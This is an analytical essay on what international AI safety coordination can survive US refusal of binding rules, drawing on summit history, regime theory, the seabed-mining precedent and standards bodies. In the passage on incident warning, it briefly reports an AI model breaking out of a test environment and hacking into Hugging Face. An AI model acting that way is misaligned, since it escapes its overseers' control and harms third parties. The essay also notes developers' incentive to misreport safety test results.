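# What safety coordination survives when the leading state refuses binding multilateral rules

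## What the United States has refused and what it still does

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of the day. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, but the models' effects cross borders. A model that helps an attacker write malicious software can do damage in countries that had no part in building it. Since 2023, governments, researchers and some of the companies have therefore looked for international coordination on AI safety, in which states or firms in different countries test models in the same way, warn each other of failures, or accept the same precautions.

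Since 2025, the United States has declined to accept binding international rules on AI safety. Some coordination is possible without them, because technical committees, testing bodies, insurers, large buyers and foreign regulators also influence what AI companies do. How much they influence American companies, and whether that influence lasts when the US government opposes it, depends first on exactly what the government has refused.

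### Treaties, rules, declarations and smaller agreements

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature. The Biden administration backed it. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the convention among the steps by which that administration embraced international institutions. A state takes on a treaty's main legal duties only when it ratifies, so one government can sign and the next can leave the treaty unratified.

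Binding rules, which a party may not lawfully ignore, can come from sources other than treaties. EU law binds companies throughout the Union, and Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point to its testing requirements for high-risk and general-purpose AI systems. Those requirements apply to American firms that sell in Europe but put no obligation on the US government, so they are not binding multilateral rules in the full sense of obligations under international law that many states have accepted.

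The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, from February 2026, is non-binding, so governments that publicly endorse it face no legal consequence if they then ignore it. Other agreements are limited to a few states and may or may not be binding. At the same Delhi summit, the United States and India signed a bilateral "AI Opportunity Partnership", and India also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which the United States had launched with a small group of partners in December 2025. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* describes the aim as securing the physical supply of silicon, with an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship". Small groups can move faster, as Camelli and de Mooij concede the OECD and the G7 do on technical standards, but they leave out most of the world. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that had no place in any existing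 international initiative on AI governance.

### The leading state and its nearest rival

The leading state is the one whose firms have the most advanced form of a technology, which for frontier AI in 2026 is the United States. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the official case for this in Delhi. He said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms lived outside the country (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He was promoting American exports, though the spending and the users are real enough. President Trump went further at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, saying "We're leading now over China by a lot" (The Straits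 Times, *Trump at UN*, 2026).

The United States has a modest lead over China in AI models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, came from Chinese developers and trailed the strongest American models by some months. Both countries are far ahead of everyone else in computing infrastructure. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, according to which American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such centres.

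Rules that leave out the United States don't cover the most advanced models, but the US government can argue that it would lose its lead if it accepted limits that didn't apply to China.

### The record from Paris to New York

The refusals break with earlier American practice, including during Trump's first term. As CSIS recounts, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under Biden, it joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

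The change became visible in February 2025, when the United States declined to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI sector. American officials had not yet rejected global governance as such, according to CSIS, so the refusal on its own could have seemed like a disagreement over one text.

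In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It did so by consensus, so Washington did not block them. On 24 September, the day before the dialogue's launch, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States did not attend the launch, though Microsoft and Meta did.

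This absence is odd because the dialogue had no power to produce what Washington objected to. Camelli and de Mooij describe an informal annual meeting for exchanging practices and reviewing scientific reports, with no negotiations, no mandate to draft treaties, and no new money from the UN's regular budget.

In early February 2026 governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain. Fewer than half of those attending endorsed a non-binding declaration of principles, and neither the United States nor China did. Two weeks later, in Delhi, Kratsios said again, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

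Washington nonetheless endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration. Accounts of the rejection, such as SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), date from Friday 20 February, before the text was public. It came out late on Saturday, and Fortune (2026) reported that both the United States and China had endorsed it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) also reports this and counts 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers. Later signatures brought the total to 91.

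Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reads the endorsement as a sign of some possible openness to voluntary cooperation, since the same government had refused a comparable text in Paris a year before. That seems right as far as it goes, but the declaration contained no concrete commitments, and its main concern, wide adoption of AI, was what Kratsios had come to Delhi to promote, so Washington did not have to give up anything it wanted to keep.

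As pressure for stronger rules grew during 2026, the American position hardened. Before the General Assembly in September, the leaders of over 20 states, most of them in Europe, called for binding rules on the safety of the most advanced systems. Neither the United States nor China supported them, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). On 22 September, Trump told the Assembly that the country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) also reports that he promised to watch AI through the Department of Justice. Trump also said the government would now call AI "super intelligence". Federal documents have used this name since 29 September, but it implies nothing about what the systems can do.

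The next day Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the two leading US laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the Security Council for international safeguards. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Kratsios replied for the US government that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build a new global structure to constrain it.

### Washington's reasons and Beijing's alternative

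The United States justifies its refusal with concerns about bureaucracy, central control and innovation. Kratsios argued at Delhi that AI "cannot lead to a brighter future if it is subject to bureaucracies", that central management in the name of safety raises the danger of tyranny, and that rules should suit particular people and so "must be local". He also argued that a focus on speculative risk protects established companies from competitors and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and he cited nuclear power, which he said had been abandoned for decades, as a warning. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objected to "burdensome regulations" and raised a strategic concern, the growing influence of the Chinese Communist Party in international bodies. These objections also reflect a disagreement about the danger itself, since Kratsios has called existential risk from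 AI an "ideological fixation" and Trump has called it a hoax.

These reasons partly conflict. If governance must be local, a strict European or Indian law deserves the same respect as a loose American one. Yet in the same speech Kratsios advised other governments against regulatory regimes that trade the capacity to build for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats". Innovation therefore seems to be the main reason. Washington also supports some common standards. Kratsios said the United States did not want to impose global standards, but the July 2025 executive order on AI exports aims to spread American technology, standards and governance models worldwide, and CSIS describes the policy as setting de facto standards by selling the American technology stack. At Delhi, the administration also announced an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks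 on a user's behalf.

China has taken the opposite position on multilateral institutions. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu criticised "unilateralism and protectionism" and called for norms that states agree by consensus. Two months earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. An accompanying Global AI Governance Action Plan made the UN the main forum. Just Security sees the plan more as a sign of where Chinese policy is heading than as a programme for carrying it out.

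CSIS also argues that Beijing sees UN-based governance as a way to blunt the American lead and win goodwill, especially among developing countries. China's record since then supports some caution about its position, because it has backed the UN as a venue but has yet to show that it would accept limits on its own developers. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework, which is weaker than support for binding rules. China stayed out of the A Coruña declaration and the September 2026 call for binding measures. At the Security Council session that month, its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models.

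### Four grades of refusal

The phrase "the American refusal" covers four kinds of act, which leave other states very different amounts of room to act. The mildest is declining a treaty, since the other states can still go ahead with it and keep talking to the state that stayed out. Declining a venue goes further, because the state will not take part in a forum whatever the topic. Rejecting all international rules in advance goes further still, because better drafting cannot win the state over. The most severe is obstruction, in which the leading state uses its power to stop others from regulating even among themselves or at home.

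| Episode | What was on offer | What Washington did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | Non-binding declaration | Left it unsigned | Declining a treaty (mildest form) |
| Security Council, September 2025 | Debate on AI governance | Rejected central control by international bodies | Declining any international rule |
| Launch of the UN dialogue, September 2025 | Non-negotiating forum | Stayed away | Declining a venue |
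| A Coruña, February 2026 | Non-binding military principles | Left them unsigned | Declining a treaty (mildest form) |
| Kratsios at Delhi, February 2026 | Summit speech | Repeated the rejection and advised others to follow | Declining any international rule |
| Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Non-binding declaration | Endorsed it | None |
| General Assembly and Security Council, September 2026 | Calls for binding measures | Rejected them | Declining any international rule |

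The refusals in Paris and A Coruña belong in the mildest grade because Washington turned down a single text each time and, in Paris at least, left its general position open. Neither involved a treaty, so no legal duty was at stake. The Delhi speech comes close to obstruction, since Kratsios told other governments that caring for their own people did not mean joining efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". But this was advice, and obstruction requires a penalty, such as a tariff or a visa ban. None of these seven episodes carried one.

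The United States could endorse the Delhi declaration while refusing international rules because the declaration contains none. The government also still intervenes with AI companies at home. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

### Four jobs for coordination

Coordination on AI safety could do four separate jobs, and they ask for very different sacrifices from the leading state.

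Common measurement means that laboratories and governments in different countries test models the same way and can compare results. Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards, and Camelli and de Mooij propose a shared evaluation framework for frontier models. The leading state gives up little by taking part, and its firms may even benefit if the tests follow their methods.

Shared warning of incidents requires whoever discovers a dangerous failure to tell the others quickly. Altman asked for "accurate and speedy" reporting and for secure channels between governments and between companies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar demand of the countries leading the technology. One such failure came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken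 out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reporting is difficult because it also exposes the reporter's weaknesses to rivals.

Minimum safeguards are precautions that every developer must take before or after releasing a model. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband had these in mind when he promised to seek a single set of global standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. With these safeguards, the leading state's firms begin to face delays and financial costs, and they will want proof that their competitors face them too.

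Limits on development would restrict how fast or how far anyone advances the technology. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed the idea. Within about a week and a half, both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models. Neither company had promised to stop releases, so neither broke a commitment, but the releases show that a general call for restraint does little to determine what companies will do.

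At the Security Council in 2026, Kratsios rejected pausing development and constraining it through a new global structure. That rules out a treaty for the last two jobs. It has much less bearing on measurement and warning, where the administration has its own work under way.

### Mechanisms that need no treaty

Several mechanisms might do some of these jobs without a binding multilateral rule. Technical standards bodies bring engineers and companies together to write common specifications, which firms follow because customers and partners expect it. Government testing institutes evaluate advanced models. The American institute still convenes its foreign counterparts, and a June 2026 executive order bears on such testing at home. Laboratories can make promises to each other or jointly to a government, as in the White House accord. Insurers can demand precautions before they cover an AI company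 or its customers, and government agencies can write safety terms into their contracts to buy AI.

Foreign governments can set market access conditions, which a product must meet before anyone can sell it in their territory, wherever its maker is based. American states can pass their own laws unless federal law displaces them (preemption). Rival governments can also hold back informally while each watches what the other does, and the talks between Trump and Xi Jinping on AI fall into this category. The leading state can retaliate against some of these mechanisms, using tariffs, sanctions or visa bans to make others drop a rule.

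## How to tell whether a mechanism constrains and lasts

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1970s about whether cooperation between countries can last without one dominant country to organise it. Whether any of these mechanisms can work against the leading state's wishes is a version of that question.

### Whether cooperation needs a dominant sponsor

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave the pessimistic answer in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He blamed the depth and length of the Great Depression on the absence of a country that would stabilise the world economy by buying other countries' unsold goods, lending abroad when private lenders stopped, and supplying cash in a panic. Britain had played this part before 1914 and could no longer afford it. The United States could afford it and would not. Other writers extended the idea beyond money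 and trade, and the political scientist Robert Keohane named it hegemonic stability theory, a hegemon being a state strong enough to set the rules for others. The argument goes like this:

1. A stable international order is a public good, so every country benefits from it, including those that pay nothing towards it.
2. Each country would therefore rather let others pay, and if all of them are small, nobody pays enough.
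3. A very large country gets so much of the benefit that it gains even if it pays the whole cost itself.
4. International order therefore appears when such a country exists and is willing to pay, and it weakens when that country declines or loses interest.

If this is right, the outlook for AI safety is poor, because the one state that could carry the cost has declined to.

Duncan Snidal made the most damaging objection to the idea that cooperation needs a dominant state in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). Even if small countries won't contribute, a few medium-sized ones may each gain enough to make sharing the cost worthwhile, and because they are few, they can easily see who is shirking. Members can also withhold many benefits of cooperation from countries that don't contribute, so those benefits aren't public goods. Testing institutes, for example, could share results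 only with governments that supply their own. But no group of middle powers can test an unreleased American model that its developer won't hand over.

Keohane himself replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that a dominant state makes institutions easier to found, but that they can survive without one. He argued that governments often fail to act on common interests because deals are hard to negotiate and hard to trust. Institutions help with both problems because they provide regular meetings and information about who has kept their promises, and because a government that cheats on one issue damages its reputation on others. Since an existing institution is easier to keep than to replace, governments go on using it after its founder has weakened. One of his cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in 1974. He judged that it did little good in the oil shortage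 of 1979 but helped governments avoid panic buying in 1980.

Keohane's argument is hard to apply to AI because he was explaining how institutions outlive a leader's decline. American AI companies are at the height of their lead, and most of the institutions don't exist yet. His argument works best for arrangements that Washington joined before it changed its mind, such as the OECD's AI principles.

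Daniel Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), put less weight on institutions and more on market size. He defined a great power as a government whose home market is so large that foreign firms can't afford to leave it, which in 2007 meant the United States and the European Union. When the great powers want similar rules, those rules take hold almost everywhere, even if many smaller states object. When they disagree, the result is either rival standards with separate followings or what Drezner called sham standards, which nobody enforces. Each great power wants rules close to the ones it already has, because those cost its own firms the least to adopt.

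Drezner mostly treats these preferences as fixed before bargaining starts, but other countries' rules can change them. *Trading Up* (David Vogel, 1995) describes how German car makers that already built cleaner cars for the American market supported stricter European emission limits, which would hurt their competitors more than themselves. A foreign rule can similarly change what an American company wants, and the company can then lobby Washington. That route matters a good deal for AI because it doesn't require other governments to persuade the US government directly.

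### Two kinds of game

Arthur Stein's *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) separates two kinds of cooperation problem, and the difference is a good predictor of which arrangements need a sponsor or an enforcer.

Suppose two countries must each choose a shape of electrical plug. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first and country B's second.

| | B chooses round pins | B chooses flat pins |
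|---|---|---|
| **A chooses round pins** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses flat pins** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both countries use round pins, a country that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 3 to 0, so nobody has to inspect or punish anyone. This is a coordination game, and the shared standard lasts even if the countries disagree about the best shape. If round pins gave A 4 and B only 2, B would complain but still use them, because 2 is better than 0. The larger country usually gets its preferred shape, which is one reason a leading state may like common standards while rejecting common rules.

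Now suppose that each country decides whether to make its companies run slow, expensive safety tests before they release a model.

| | B requires tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips tests** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B requires tests, A gets 4 by skipping them and 3 by requiring them. If B skips them, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by requiring. A therefore skips tests whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to test will not hold unless someone can detect and penalize cheating, although the prospect of meeting again many times can provide some of the deterrence.

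Stein called the plug problem a dilemma of common aversions, since both sides mainly want to avoid a mismatch, and the testing problem a dilemma of common interests. A convention is enough to solve the plug problem, but to solve the testing problem, governments must also agree on what counts as cheating and have some way to detect it.

Agreeing on a common method for testing AI models resembles agreeing on a plug standard, but reporting the results honestly resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer gains if its model looks safer than it is. A shared method could therefore spread easily while the reported scores remained unreliable.

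The payoffs also depend on what governments believe about the danger. If each country thinks that skipping tests puts its own population at serious risk, skipping while the other side tests might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each country then prefers to test as long as the other does. Both can still end up skipping tests and getting 2 each, since testing alone yields only 1, but they would do so out of mistrust rather than the temptation to cheat. It therefore matters that Trump and Kratsios dismiss the largest risks from AI, because a government that believed in those risks would need less enforcement to keep its promises.

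### Compliance and depth

Governments comply with most of the agreements they join, with little enforcement. In the early 1990s, legal scholars led by Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded from this that help and discussion keep states in line better than punishment does. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the facts but rejected the conclusion, arguing that compliance is high because states tend to write agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway.

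They measured an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without it. They expected deeper agreements to need stronger enforcement, because the more a state gives up by complying, the more it gains by cheating. The Delhi declaration had almost no depth for Washington, which already wanted wide adoption of AI. A laboratory's promise to run safety evaluations it was already running is shallow by the same measure.

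The objection to this test is that nobody can observe what a state would have done otherwise, but some evidence bears on the question. Plans from before a rule existed show what a company intended, and comparable companies outside the rule show what it might have done. Conduct after a rule lapses is better evidence than either. It also helps to know who fought the rule, since companies rarely spend money lobbying against something that costs them nothing.

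Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) rates international arrangements on three scales: how strongly they oblige, how precisely they are worded, and how far they hand interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. Hard law scores high on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one. Soft law is quicker to agree, and governments choose it when they don't want to give up much sovereignty or don't yet know how a rule will affect them. Hard law makes promises more credible, which matters most when states have much to gain from cheating.

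Soft law is therefore often good enough for coordination games but often too weak for a prisoner's dilemma. But an arrangement can be binding without a treaty. An insurance policy or a government purchasing contract sets precise obligations that a court will enforce. These contracts bind companies rather than states, and in frontier AI, companies do most of what anyone wants to constrain.

### Four stress tests

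A mechanism can change what the leading state or its firms do and still fail as soon as conditions become unfavorable. Four kinds of pressure show whether it lasts.

**A new government.** An arrangement passes this test if the conduct it covers continues after the people who made it leave office and successors with no obligation to keep it take over. Executive orders are especially vulnerable. President Trump, for example, revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

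An arrangement is tested when its parties would lose more by keeping to it or gain more by breaking it. For AI, this could happen when a rival catches up or a new model is expected to bring in large revenue. Many arrangements look solid only because nobody has yet had a reason to break them.

When one member cheats or walks out, the others can punish it, carry on without it, or follow it. In a coordination game, a breach mainly hurts whoever commits it, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gives everyone else a reason to stop complying.

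A powerful state retaliates when it punishes those who apply a rule. This goes further than breaching the rule, because the state is trying to remove it for everybody rather than just escape it.

An arrangement that has faced none of these pressures has not been shown to be durable. Depth has to be assessed first, because an arrangement that requires nothing will pass all four.

### The Law of the Sea

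The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982, covers nearly everything that states do at sea. Its rules for navigation and coastal waters mostly followed existing practice, but its rules for the deep seabed were new. They put seabed minerals that lie outside any country's jurisdiction under the International Seabed Authority, which grants contracts to explore and mine. The European Union and 168 countries have now joined the convention, but the United States never has.

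President Reagan objected to the treaty's seabed part in his *Statement on United States Actions Concerning the Conference* (1982). The following March he announced that the United States would still follow the rules on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation and overflight (Reagan Library, 1983). His announcement is often used as an example of a great power following a treaty it rejected. Later administrations of both parties continued the policy, even after China's breach. American warships kept sailing through waters that China claims in the South China Sea after Beijing rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling against those claims.

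But this half of the convention has little depth for the United States. Reagan said that the provisions "generally confirm existing maritime law and practice", and a country with the world's strongest navy wants open seas anyway. His main concession was to recognise other countries' rights off their own coasts, as long as they recognised American rights in those waters. The same day, he claimed a 200-mile economic zone for the United States.

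Accepting the seabed half would have meant giving something up, and Reagan conceded nothing on it. In the same statement, he called deep seabed mining a lawful freedom open to all nations and said American firms could exploit the minerals "when the market permits". The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 already allowed the government to license mining in international waters until a treaty took over, and the government issued the first exploration licences in 1984. In 1994 other governments rewrote the seabed rules to meet American objections, and the Clinton administration signed the revision, but the Senate never approved it.

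For four decades no American company mined the international seabed commercially. The simpler explanation is that mining there didn't pay, rather than that companies respected the authority. The restraint ended once the minerals looked valuable enough. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14285* (2025), dated 24 April, told officials to speed up exploration licences and commercial mining permits beyond national jurisdiction under the 1980 act. It cited the security of mineral supplies and China's growing influence, and didn't mention the seabed authority. It did call for a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible, an idea also found in the system it bypassed.

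Two of the stress tests, a new government and more to lose from restraint, happened at the same time here, so I can't cleanly separate their effects. Trump's first administration issued no such order, which suggests to me that the minerals' rising strategic value mattered more than the party in power.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has gone furthest. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), it announced shortly after the order that it would pursue mining through its American subsidiary. Two other subsidiaries, registered in Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts from the seabed authority. The areas in the American applications overlap substantially with those contract areas, as Antsygina explains in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*.

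The authority has no power over the United States but has some over those two subsidiaries. In July 2025 its council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations, and in March 2026 it noted that two of them needed specific attention. The Nauru subsidiary sued in June. On 18 July a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea declined to halt the inquiry but ordered the authority to follow due process and explain its questions, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). Two days later the council extended the subsidiary's contract by five years.

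Greenpeace International condemned the extension as a sign that companies can escape consequences by suing. Antsygina is more patient because the inquiry had found no breach at that point, and the authority can still suspend or end the contract if it finds a serious one. That seems legally right, but the company has kept its place in the international system while it seeks permission to mine outside it. The company was also willing to sue over the contract, so the authority still has something it wants.

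The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the American licences, has certified The Metals Company's exploration application. On 30 September, conservation groups sued over the lack of public documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., passed an early check in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its licence and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). As of that date, the United States had prepared the way for mining outside the authority but had not yet permitted The Metals Company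 to begin.

The US government sold its first seabed mining leases in November, off American Samoa, despite a judge's finding that regulators had broken wildlife protection law (Euronews, *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling*, 2026). Those leases are a separate matter because they cover 31.5 million acres of federal waters (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026), where the seabed authority has no claim.

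The other members' response to the American departure is harder to read. The authority's annual session ended this summer without agreement on mining rules (dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026)). This could be a sign of paralysis, but delay also suits the governments that oppose mining in international waters for now, which number more than 40 according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The response would be clearer if a member licensed mining on its own or punished a company that helps the Americans. Greenpeace International wants governments to act against Allseas, the Swiss-Dutch offshore company that has agreed to supply The Metals Company's American subsidiary with technology. The main pressure on the authority so far has come from a contractor's lawsuit, so the case offers little evidence on the retaliation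 test.

Some duties may bind the United States even though it never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining are customary international law, which also binds states outside the convention. He bases this partly on American practice and partly on an older treaty, the 1958 Convention on the High Seas. The argument is plausible, but the Law of the Sea Convention's compulsory courts can't hear a case against a country that isn't a party. Mathlouthi proposes that the International Seabed Authority's council request a non-binding advisory opinion instead.

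### Failures that nobody remembers

In 2020, a list of rules that the United States followed without joining could reasonably have included the seabed rules. American conduct had not contradicted them, because the pressure that later ended the restraint had not yet arrived. Lists of successes usually include some rules that have not yet faced such pressure.

They also leave out most of the failures. People looking for hopeful precedents will think of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, but few will think of the voluntary code of conduct for outer space that the European Union proposed in 2008 and that governments failed to adopt after talks in New York in 2015. No disaster followed and no institution was left to write its history, so the code rarely comes up in discussions of what soft agreements can do. Downs and colleagues warned of a selection problem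 in which states pick the agreements they can easily keep. Historians and advocates then select again from those agreements, usually favouring the ones that worked.

The bias can also run towards failure. Technical agreements that work for decades, such as standard dimensions for shipping containers, attract little attention because nobody fights over them, while a dramatic collapse can stay famous for a century. For any precedent, it is useful to ask how many similar attempts people made and what became of the rest. Nobody has a complete count of voluntary promises by companies, so even a long list of kept promises gives little idea of how often companies keep them.

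## Technical standards bodies

The US government objects less to technical standards than to most other shared rules for AI, and American companies help write many of them. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out, by consensus, rules or specifications for repeated use. One standard, for example, specifies how a browser and a website agree on an encryption key. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it.

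Governments issue regulations and can punish people who ignore them. A certificate is a statement, usually from an outside auditor, that a product or organisation meets a standard. A guideline gives advice and contains no requirements that an auditor could check. In AI, the EU's AI Act is a regulation, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for which companies can earn certificates, and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework is a guideline. A company that says it "aligns with" the framework has proved much less than one that has passed an audit.

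### Votes and hums

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their information technology standards together. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. The American member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation. Under the current directives, ISO/IEC (2026), a standard goes through these steps:

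1. Someone with the right to do so, often a national body, proposes a project. Two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve it, and at least four or five must promise to send experts.
2. A working group of experts, who act in a personal capacity, writes a draft.
3. National bodies comment on the draft until the committee's chair judges that they have reached consensus, meaning that no important group still opposes it on a substantial issue.
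4. All national bodies vote over twelve weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons.
5. If the text then changes, a final six-week vote applies the same thresholds.

The United States has one vote, the same as Luxembourg. If 40 countries vote, it takes 11 to block a text. But by the time they vote, the country that supplied the first draft and the most experts has usually settled much of the content.

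The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's main technical protocols, has no national members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue. Chairs sometimes ask people in a meeting to hum for or against a proposal, which gives a sense of the room without a count. *On Consensus* (Resnick 2014) explains why participants don't just vote. Chairs look for technical objections that nobody has answered, so a hundred people in favour and five against may not amount to rough consensus if the five have found a real flaw. After the working group agrees, the whole IETF can comment, and a steering group makes the final decision. No country has a veto, but the process depends heavily on the chairs' judgement, and an employer with many engineers can fill a mailing list with its staff.

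### How a voluntary document gains force

Laws can give standards legal effect. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished AI standard against the AI Act and, if the two match, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities initially assume they have met the legal duties it covers. Companies may comply in another way, but they must prove it themselves. In the US, Texas's 2025 AI law gives a defence to companies that substantially comply with the federal government's voluntary framework.

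Trade law also gives governments a reason to adopt international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires them to base their product rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, so it is easier to defend, and exporters can object to rules that depart from the standard. This has less force for AI because the agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. The WTO's appeals body also stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

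Large buyers can get manufacturers to follow a technical standard. US federal agencies can only buy encryption products that a laboratory has validated against the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Manufacturers who want those sales build to NIST's standards, and few of them make a separate product for other customers.

### A back door in an international standard

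Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of the algorithms that software used to stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long stream. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. In each round it multiplied P by s and took one coordinate of the result as the new s. It then multiplied Q by the new s and output most of one coordinate of the result.

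Suppose that whoever chose the points also knew a number d for which P = dQ. That person could recover the point sQ from one output by trying the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and a coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, which determines every later output. Nobody else can feasibly calculate d from P and Q.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and the two elliptic curve points it uses. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the algorithm got into an ISO standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted supported an ISO/IEC draft on random numbers that did not include it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that did. The standard published in 2005 included the algorithm, and NIST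 adopted it in 2006.

Papers in 2006 showed that the output of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardised by NIST, was biased. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers explained publicly how a back door in it could work. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers needed to use the back door, and it kept the algorithm. Dozens of commercial products continued to offer it. RSA Security made it the default in one of its software libraries, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million in a deal to set that default.

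This changed in September 2013, when newspapers reported, from documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance the following April and opened a review of how it writes cryptographic standards. It removed the algorithm from the final text in 2015. The responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, issued *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011*, which traced the concerns to the default settings. For six years before the leak, outside experts had argued publicly and correctly against the leading state's standard but couldn't get it withdrawn.

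### The engineers' answer to mass surveillance

The IETF reacted faster, partly because it had no national delegations to consult. In *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) recorded the IETF's consensus that mass surveillance is an attack on users' privacy and that protocol designers should work against it where they can. They treated the watcher's motive as irrelevant because a protocol can't distinguish a friendly intelligence agency from a criminal. They also conceded that the IETF doesn't control whether anyone deploys its specifications.

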